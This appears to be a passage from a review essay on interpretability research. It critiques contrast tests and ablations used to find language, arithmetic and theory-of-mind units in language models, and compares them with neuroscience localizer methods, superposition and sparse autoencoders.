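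*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling grammar units in the attention and feed-forward parts of a model lowered accuracy by about 3 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for random units. In the residual stream, disabling grammar units did almost the same damage as disabling random units. This kind of analysis can therefore fail in the residual stream even when it works in other parts of a model.

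Nobody appears to have repeated AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment with controls matched for both layer and activation size. A fairly simple way to do this would be to match each language unit with an unselected unit in the same layer whose activation changes by about the same amount when it is disabled. Some outlier units would have no match, so researchers would need to report the results with and without them.

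Such controls could shrink the effect considerably in models where removing a few dozen units causes most of the damage. They seem less likely to eliminate it in every model, since removing matched controls did little harm in the study of seven languages. Even if the effect survived, it would not show that the units serve only language.

### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the experiment with contrasts for arithmetic and theory of mind. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, a set of four-choice mathematics questions, and the theory-of-mind units on ToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object and the model has to work out where a character will look for it.

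In averages calculated from their results, removing selective units lowered scores slightly more than removing random units. Removing the arithmetic units lowered MATH scores by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random units. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on ToMi's false-belief questions by 10.8 points, compared with 7.9 for random units. The researchers count three of the ten models as having specialised reasoning units and four as having specialised theory-of-mind units.

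Even in the three models with apparent reasoning units, the evidence is weak. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected more damage on harder questions and report this pattern in all three. But in Phi-3.5-Mini, the published scores fall by 14 points on the easiest questions and less than 5 on the hardest. The model was closer to chance on the hard questions, so its scores had less room to fall, but the result still doesn't support the prediction. In Gemma-1.1-7B, the losses at the five difficulty levels were 4.4, 2.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 3.3 points, with no clear trend.

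Removing random units sometimes did more damage than removing selected ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered false-belief accuracy from 82 to 77 percent, while removing random units lowered it to 47 percent.

The results for Phi-3.5-Mini also show that a change in how a model answers can look like the loss of an ability if a study reports only false-belief questions. After researchers removed the theory-of-mind units, the model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51 to 18 percent, but its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86 to 98 percent. That is what would happen if the model chose the object's real location more often, regardless of what the character had seen. Removing random units had almost the same effect.

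Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the language study, tested the arithmetic and theory-of-mind contrasts on more models and tasks. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models had 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. The team compared the effects of setting to zero the highest-scoring 1 percent of units, the lowest-scoring 1 percent, and 15 random sets of the same size.

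Removing the highest-scoring units did not do significantly more damage than either control on any of the six benchmarks.

Removing the arithmetic units hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did, which argues against specialised theory-of-mind units. Testing for a double dissociation also requires comparing the two sets' effects on mathematics, but Jamaa and colleagues don't report how removing the theory-of-mind units affected it. If removing the arithmetic units did more damage on both kinds of task, those units might be more important in general.

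The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Jamaa and colleagues didn't test language units.

| | AlKhamissi, language | AlKhamissi, other contrasts | Jamaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimuli per condition | 240 | 100 for arithmetic, 10 for theory of mind | 100 for arithmetic, 10 for theory of mind |
| Models | 10, up to 13 billion parameters | 10, up to 13 billion parameters | 16, up to 90 billion parameters |
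| Random sets per model | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Benchmarks | 3 | 1 for each contrast | 3 for each contrast |
| Model's answer | Most probable option | Most probable option | Letter the model generates |
| More damage than random units | In all ten models | In three or four models | Not significant across models |

The most important difference is probably the contrast itself. Sentences and non-words differ in almost everything that makes text meaningful, so units that distinguish them may be necessary for processing any ordinary text. The other contrasts compare two sets of readable texts that differ in far fewer ways, and the theory-of-mind contrast estimates the difference from only ten stories per condition.

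The method of analysis also matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for specialisation in individual models, where chance differences between three random sets could produce a few apparent successes. Jamaa and colleagues tested for an average effect across models, which could miss specialised units that only some models have. With 11 models, a difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for their test to detect it 80 percent of the time. With the five vision-language models, it would have to be about 1.7. Their results therefore don't rule out a modest effect.

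Asking for a letter may have made the effect harder to see. Removing units might leave a model able to work out the answer but unable to give it in the required format, and removing any set of units could cause this failure. With larger story collections, Tsvilodub and colleagues did find an effect specific to theory-of-mind units, but it was small, so poor stimuli are unlikely to explain the whole difference between theory of mind and language.

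### Finding the parts that are enough for a task

Ablation can show that a network needs certain units, but not that they are enough to perform the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that preserve its performance on a task when researchers disrupt all the others.

To find the circuit for agreement between subject and verb, they gave a model phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", which requires a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet", which requires a singular one. They estimated how much each connection mattered and kept the most important ones. For the other connections, they used activations from the second phrase while the model processed the first. They then calculated how much of the original performance remained:

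faithfulness = (circuit's score − disrupted model's score) / (full model's score − disrupted model's score)

The score here is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs. If the full model scores 0.6, the fully disrupted model −0.6 and the circuit 0.42, faithfulness is (0.42 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

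They did this for ten tasks in five models. Five tested the form of language, such as grammar and plurals, and five tested its use, such as tracking objects and recalling capital cities. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much the connections in two circuits overlapped. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. If a model had one network for the form of language, the overlap between form tasks should have been much higher.

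The researchers also tested each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form tasks worked better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and the reverse was true of circuits for use tasks. This suggests some division between the two kinds of ability, even though the circuits share few connections.

These results don't directly contradict the ablation of language units. Hanna and colleagues treated each attention head and each whole feed-forward network as one component, so they couldn't tell whether two tasks used different neurons within the same component. The language contrast may also have found units that all these tasks need. Such units could be missing from all the circuits, because the method keeps only connections that matter for the difference between two well-formed inputs.

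*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* shows that the choice between ranking neurons by activation and by estimated influence can change which languages appear to have their own neurons. The clearest separations between broader domains, in Dobs and colleagues' image network and Han and colleagues' language models, came from ranking parts by their effect on a task. Researchers could test whether activation contrasts miss these parts by applying both rankings to the same models and comparing how much removing the selected parts harms performance on the same tasks.

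## Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The contrast test comes from brain imaging, where it depends on assumptions about how mental processes combine and how brain tissue is arranged. Some of these assumptions are false for neural networks, and a few others have no counterpart in them.

### The subtraction assumption

Contrast tests derive from the subtraction method of Franciscus Donders, a nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist. He compared people's simple reaction times with their reaction times when they also had to make a choice (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015, *Donders is dead*). If the two times were 200 and 280 milliseconds, he would conclude that choosing takes 80 milliseconds.

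That conclusion assumes that the added step leaves the others unchanged, which is known as pure insertion. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the idea that separable mental processes exist and, to a first approximation, don't influence each other.

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) tested the assumption with a factorial design, which varies two things separately and measures every combination. One area of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and this response changed greatly when they also had to retrieve the objects' names. Retrieving a name by itself did not activate the area. The table shows this kind of result with invented numbers.

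| | No naming | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| No object | 1 | 1 |
| Object | 3 | 5 |

Naming adds 5 − 3 = 2 when there is an object and 1 − 1 = 0 when there is none, so the effect is an interaction of 2 − 0 = 2. A subtraction study would compare only naming an object with seeing it, and would attribute the difference of 2 to naming itself. Detecting the interaction requires all four values in the table.

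In a network, pure insertion fails because units can combine their inputs nonlinearly. Suppose a unit computes pitch + beat − 1 and then sets negative results to zero, where pitch and beat are each 0 or 1. Music has both and gives 1, while a siren (pitch only) and a ticking clock (beat only) each give 0. Subtracting the siren's response from the music's seems to isolate the response to a beat, and subtracting the clock's seems to isolate the response to pitch, but the unit responds only when both are present.

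Most language models also rescale the residual stream before each block, which is a further source of interaction. If the target text adds something that raises the stream's root mean square from 1 to 1.25, everything else in the stream enters the next block 20 percent smaller. The target condition therefore changes the input to every neuron in that block, including neurons unrelated to the domain. The resulting difference in activation is real, but it can't show which process caused it.

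### The dispute over localizers

In 2006, *NeuroImage* published a debate about functional localizers. Karl Friston and colleagues argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that a localizer scan often consists of conditions taken out of a factorial experiment. In their view, such scans can be unnecessary and can bias the description of what a region does. Friston and Henson (2006) restated the alternative in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, which is to include the localizing contrast in the main experiment, cross it with the other conditions, and use it to decide where to look, without averaging over the whole region.

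Friston and Henson mainly object that using a separate localizer means assuming a region's preference is the same in every context. For example, people might do a memory task while they look at the localizer's faces and objects, and a different task in the main experiment. The two tasks could engage different functions and even different regions. They add that an average over a region is an unbiased estimate only if the whole region responds uniformly, and that studying one region can't show whether others respond the same way.

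Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended localizers in *Divide and conquer*. They cite the variation in where regions lie and the need to avoid circular analysis, and they argue that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels makes small effects easier to detect. They agree that one region gives a narrow view, but point out that researchers can combine several localizers with an analysis of the whole brain. They also argue that whether a region is uniform is a question to test, and that using a localizer doesn't commit anyone to an answer.

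A localizer can lead to a more specific question. Epstein and Kanwisher found a brain area that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They then measured its response to furnished rooms, empty rooms, and the furniture alone. It responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, so the layout of the room was enough to explain the response.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a factorial design makes a separate localizer unnecessary. Saxe and colleagues objected that the effect used to choose a region can't be measured fairly on the same data. Friston and Henson replied that nobody would test that effect, and that the other effects are independent of it, just as the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference. But the sum and difference are independent only if both numbers vary equally. In an experiment with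 four conditions, one unusually variable condition can make the effects depend on each other. Network researchers can avoid the problem by choosing units on one set of stimuli and measuring every effect on another.

Much of the dispute concerns limited scanner time. Saxe and colleagues warn that extra conditions leave fewer observations for the comparisons that matter. This is hardly a problem for networks, so researchers can use full factorial designs and test every unit, as Friston and Henson recommend, and still keep separate data for selecting units, as Saxe and colleagues recommend.

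The objection about context applies to networks too. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected language units using isolated strings of 12 words or non-words. They then removed the units and measured the effect partly on GLUE tasks, where each prompt contained two solved examples before the question. A unit that responds more strongly to sentences than to non-words in isolation may not do so inside such a prompt. Presenting both kinds of string alone and inside a prompt would show whether the difference in response depends on context.

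Running a localizer on a trained network with the same stimuli normally selects the same units every time, whereas the results in brains can vary. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) gave 45 volunteers localizer scans for words and for objects, and reported in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* that the selected voxels varied between scans of the same person.

### Voxels, units and anatomy

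Each voxel reflects the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to Saxe and colleagues. This hides differences between neighbouring neurons, but it also means that a clearly selective voxel is evidence that neurons with similar preferences lie close together. Suppose 10 percent of neurons prefer music, 10 percent prefer speech equally strongly, and both kinds are scattered at random. In a voxel with 300,000 neurons, the two groups would almost cancel out, because the surplus of one over the other would rarely exceed a quarter of one percent of the neurons. A scanner would therefore find no music voxels or speech voxels. A selective network unit is a single number, so it provides no evidence that units with similar preferences lie near it.

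Anatomy also helps researchers decide which voxels belong to a region. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes functional regions that lie in approximately the same place in virtually every neurotypical person. Saxe and colleagues recommend identifying a region by both its response and its location. For example, the fusiform face area is a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that responds more strongly to faces than to objects, and a voxel elsewhere with the same response isn't counted as part of it.

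The units in a top-k set don't have a location in the way brain regions do. AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units are spread over many layers, and within a layer, coordinate 300 is no closer to coordinate 301 than to coordinate 4,000. So researchers can't use a mismatch between a unit's preference and its neighbours' as grounds for discarding it, or check whether another model has language units in the same place. Depth is the only rough equivalent, and it allows only broad comparisons, such as between middle and late layers.

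The lack of location also makes the term "language network" less informative for a model. In a brain, the term refers to a set of regions that recurs across people, while in a model it refers to whichever units scored highest, which might be unrelated. Connections could be a substitute for anatomy, since researchers know every connection in a model exactly. They could test whether selected units in later layers depend more on selected units in earlier layers than on other units in those same earlier layers.

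### A language model whose units have positions

Rathi and colleagues gave the units of TopoLM positions so that they could compare its organisation with the brain's. TopoLM has 12 blocks, and each attention layer and feed-forward layer has 784 output units arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. The researchers assigned the positions at random, then trained the model to predict text while keeping this spatial loss low in each layer:

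spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and d)

Here r lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between the two units. The loss is 0 when r rises in exact proportion to d, so that nearby units have the most similar activations, and 1 when the relationship is reversed. Calculating the loss for only five small neighbourhoods per layer at each step saved computation.

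The units that the language contrast selected in TopoLM formed clusters. The researchers discarded clusters with fewer than 10 units, much as a neuroscientist might ignore an isolated voxel. They also compared verbs with nouns and measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbouring units have unrelated preferences and near 1 when their preferences are very similar. The table compares TopoLM with human fMRI data and with a model trained the same way but without the spatial loss.

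| | Individual units | After imitating fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Model without spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Human brain | – | 0.96 |

The blurring that imitates fMRI raised the ordinary model's clustering score from 0.11 to 0.60, even though its units have no meaningful positions. Part of the clustering seen in brain scans could therefore come from the measurement, but the ordinary model's score stayed well below the brain's.

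TopoLM, which was trained with the spatial loss, scored somewhat lower than the ordinary model on the BLiMP grammar benchmark (0.71 versus 0.76) but slightly higher on GLUE (0.68 versus 0.65). Unlike the brain's language areas, TopoLM's language units did not respond more strongly to ordinary sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The ordinary model didn't match the brain's response profile either, so the spatial loss is probably not the cause.

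In TopoLM, contrast tests can check whether selective units cluster together, as well as how each unit scores. But training imposed the clustering, so the result doesn't show that language models need it. Each layer also has its own map, and Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike a brain, the model has no continuous tissue across layers.

### How the choice of axes changes the result

A list of activations is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the same information can be written using other axes. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 1 for music and 0 for speech, and unit 2 the reverse. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with two new units:

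new unit 1 = (unit 1 + unit 2) / √2

new unit 2 = (unit 1 − unit 2) / √2

| Unit | Music | Speech | Signed difference | Difference in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| New unit 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| New unit 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |

New unit 1 shows no contrast between music and speech. New unit 2 shows a larger contrast than either original unit if the test keeps the signs, but none if it compares magnitudes. No information is lost, because adding the two new units and dividing by √2 gives back the original unit 1.

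The rotation also changes which units look shared. If rain gives both original units an activation of 0, it gives both new units 0 as well. New unit 1 then responds equally to music and speech but not to rain, so it looks shared, although each original unit was specific to one domain. The rotation also changes the effects of ablation. Setting original unit 1 to zero erases the response to music and leaves the response to speech intact. Setting new unit 2 to zero gives music and speech the same activations, so the double dissociation disappears.

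Treating individual coordinates as units is a serious problem in the residual stream. The blocks read the stream by multiplying it by weights, so a programmer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. The rescaling before each block doesn't prevent this, because a rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, and any separate scaling of each coordinate can be merged into the weights. The top 1 percent of units chosen from the rotated model could be quite different. The studies by AlKhamissi and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues both selected coordinates of the stream.

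The original axes aren't entirely arbitrary. Outlier units have large values that a random rotation would spread across the whole stream, so training must treat some axes differently from others. Repeating the language ablation on randomly rotated streams would show whether the original coordinates matter more than rotated ones.

The problem is smaller for neurons that follow a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns activations of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. In the rotated axes, the same activations are 0 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating them back gives 1 and −1. The rotated network would therefore compute something different. This is more reason to treat individual neurons as natural units, including the filters in Kim and colleagues' music network and the neurons that Han and colleagues studied, though each neuron may still represent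 more than one thing.

### More features than units

A network can also represent more properties, or features, than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition and demonstrates it in small networks. The table shows how two units could represent three kinds of sound.

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Speech | −0.5 | 0.87 |
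| Birdsong | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect music by reading unit 1 and ignoring negative values. It can detect speech by computing −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2, which gives about 1 for speech and −0.5 for the other two features. If music and speech occur together, their activations add up to 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.87 in unit 2, and both detectors give only 0.5. The arrangement works best when the features seldom occur together.

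A contrast of music with the other sounds would select unit 1, but the network also uses unit 1 to represent speech and birdsong. Researchers call such units polysemantic. No rotation can solve the problem, because two axes can't provide a separate unit for each of three features.

Instead of selecting units, one can look for a direction in the space of activations. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for the control set from those for the target set, across all units. In the rotation example, this gives (1, −1) in the original axes and (0, 1.41) in the new ones. These are the same vector, so the result doesn't depend on the axes.

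Wu, Zhao and Chen used this method in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* To find a direction for Paris, they averaged the residual stream over a few sentences about the city, some of which described it without naming it, and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. Adding the direction while the model wrote a neutral story turned the story toward the Eiffel Tower while keeping the text fluent. Fixing the activation of the most selective neuron only made the output worse. Adding the direction too strongly also degraded the output, so the effect rose with strength and then fell.

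That is some evidence that groups of units represent concepts better than single units do. But the comparison is uneven, because adding a direction can change thousands of coordinates, while a neuron has a fixed and much narrower influence. Wu, Zhao and Chen also tested random directions and directions for a rival concept, such as Tokyo. These controls show that adding the Paris direction has a specific effect, but not that the model uses that direction when it reads about Paris.

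Confounds affect directions as much as they affect units. Suppose one axis represents music and another represents loudness. If the music clips average 1 and 3 on these axes and the control clips average 0 and 1, the "music direction" is the difference, (1, 2). It points more toward loudness (cosine similarity 0.89) than toward music (0.45).

Sparse autoencoders address superposition more directly. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a few directions at a time:

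activations ≈ constant + sum of (feature strength × feature direction)

A sparse autoencoder can have many more features than the model has units, and training penalises it for using many at once. An autoencoder with three features could in principle recover music, speech and birdsong from the two units above. Training requires no domain labels, but researchers still need labelled stimuli or human judgement to find out what each feature represents.

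Researchers have begun to apply the method to audio. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a music-generating transformer and labeled the features with automated methods. They found familiar musical concepts as well as consistent patterns with no established name.

Sorting features by domain, as Aparin and colleagues did in *AudioSAE*, again requires a contrast test. Pooled control sets and confounds can mislead researchers about features just as they can about units. Autoencoders often have several times as many features as the model has units, so researchers also have more tests to correct for.

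The number of music features also depends on the autoencoder's size. A small one might learn a single feature for music, while a larger one trained on the same activations might learn separate features for drums, strings and singing. The drum feature would be inactive for most music clips, so a contrast between averages could rank it low even if it detected drums perfectly. Researchers can compare autoencoders of different sizes, but none of them gives the one correct list of features.

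### Face cells and a microprocessor

The label "face cell" can mislead even though these neurons do prefer faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in and around the face patches of macaques while the monkeys viewed hundreds of objects. Each neuron's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from a network trained to recognise objects in general accounted for this relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. The team concluded that the cells are tuned to general visual properties that faces have to a high degree.

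*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* estimated each face cell's preferred axis (the combination of visual features that raises its response most) once from faces and once from other objects. The two axes initially agreed, as expected if the cells used a general code. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the code for faces switched to a different axis. Over the whole response, the axes for faces and objects were uncorrelated. A cell can therefore start with a general code and switch to a face-specific one, and averaging its response over time would hide the switch. In language models, averaging over tokens could hide a similar change.

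Removing parts can also produce a misleading label. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the chip that ran early video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of three games. A researcher might call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, but it performs a basic operation, such as part of an addition, that has no particular connection to any game and that the other two games happened not to need.

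A defender of contrast tests can reply that network researchers have far better tools than neuroscientists. They can record every unit, present as many stimuli as they like, and disable or replace any activation exactly. Hanna and colleagues note that optogenetics, which controls neurons with light and is more precise than magnetic stimulation, is available only in non-human animals.

Jonas and Kording had the same advantages. They could record and disable every transistor in the simulation, but disabling one still suggested the wrong function. Complete access also lets researchers correct such a mistake. Setting the inputs to the supposed Donkey Kong transistor and its neighbours to every combination of 0 and 1 would show that together they add numbers, whichever game is running. For a music unit, researchers could similarly vary pitch, beat and other properties separately, then trace how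 later layers use the unit's output for music and for other sounds.
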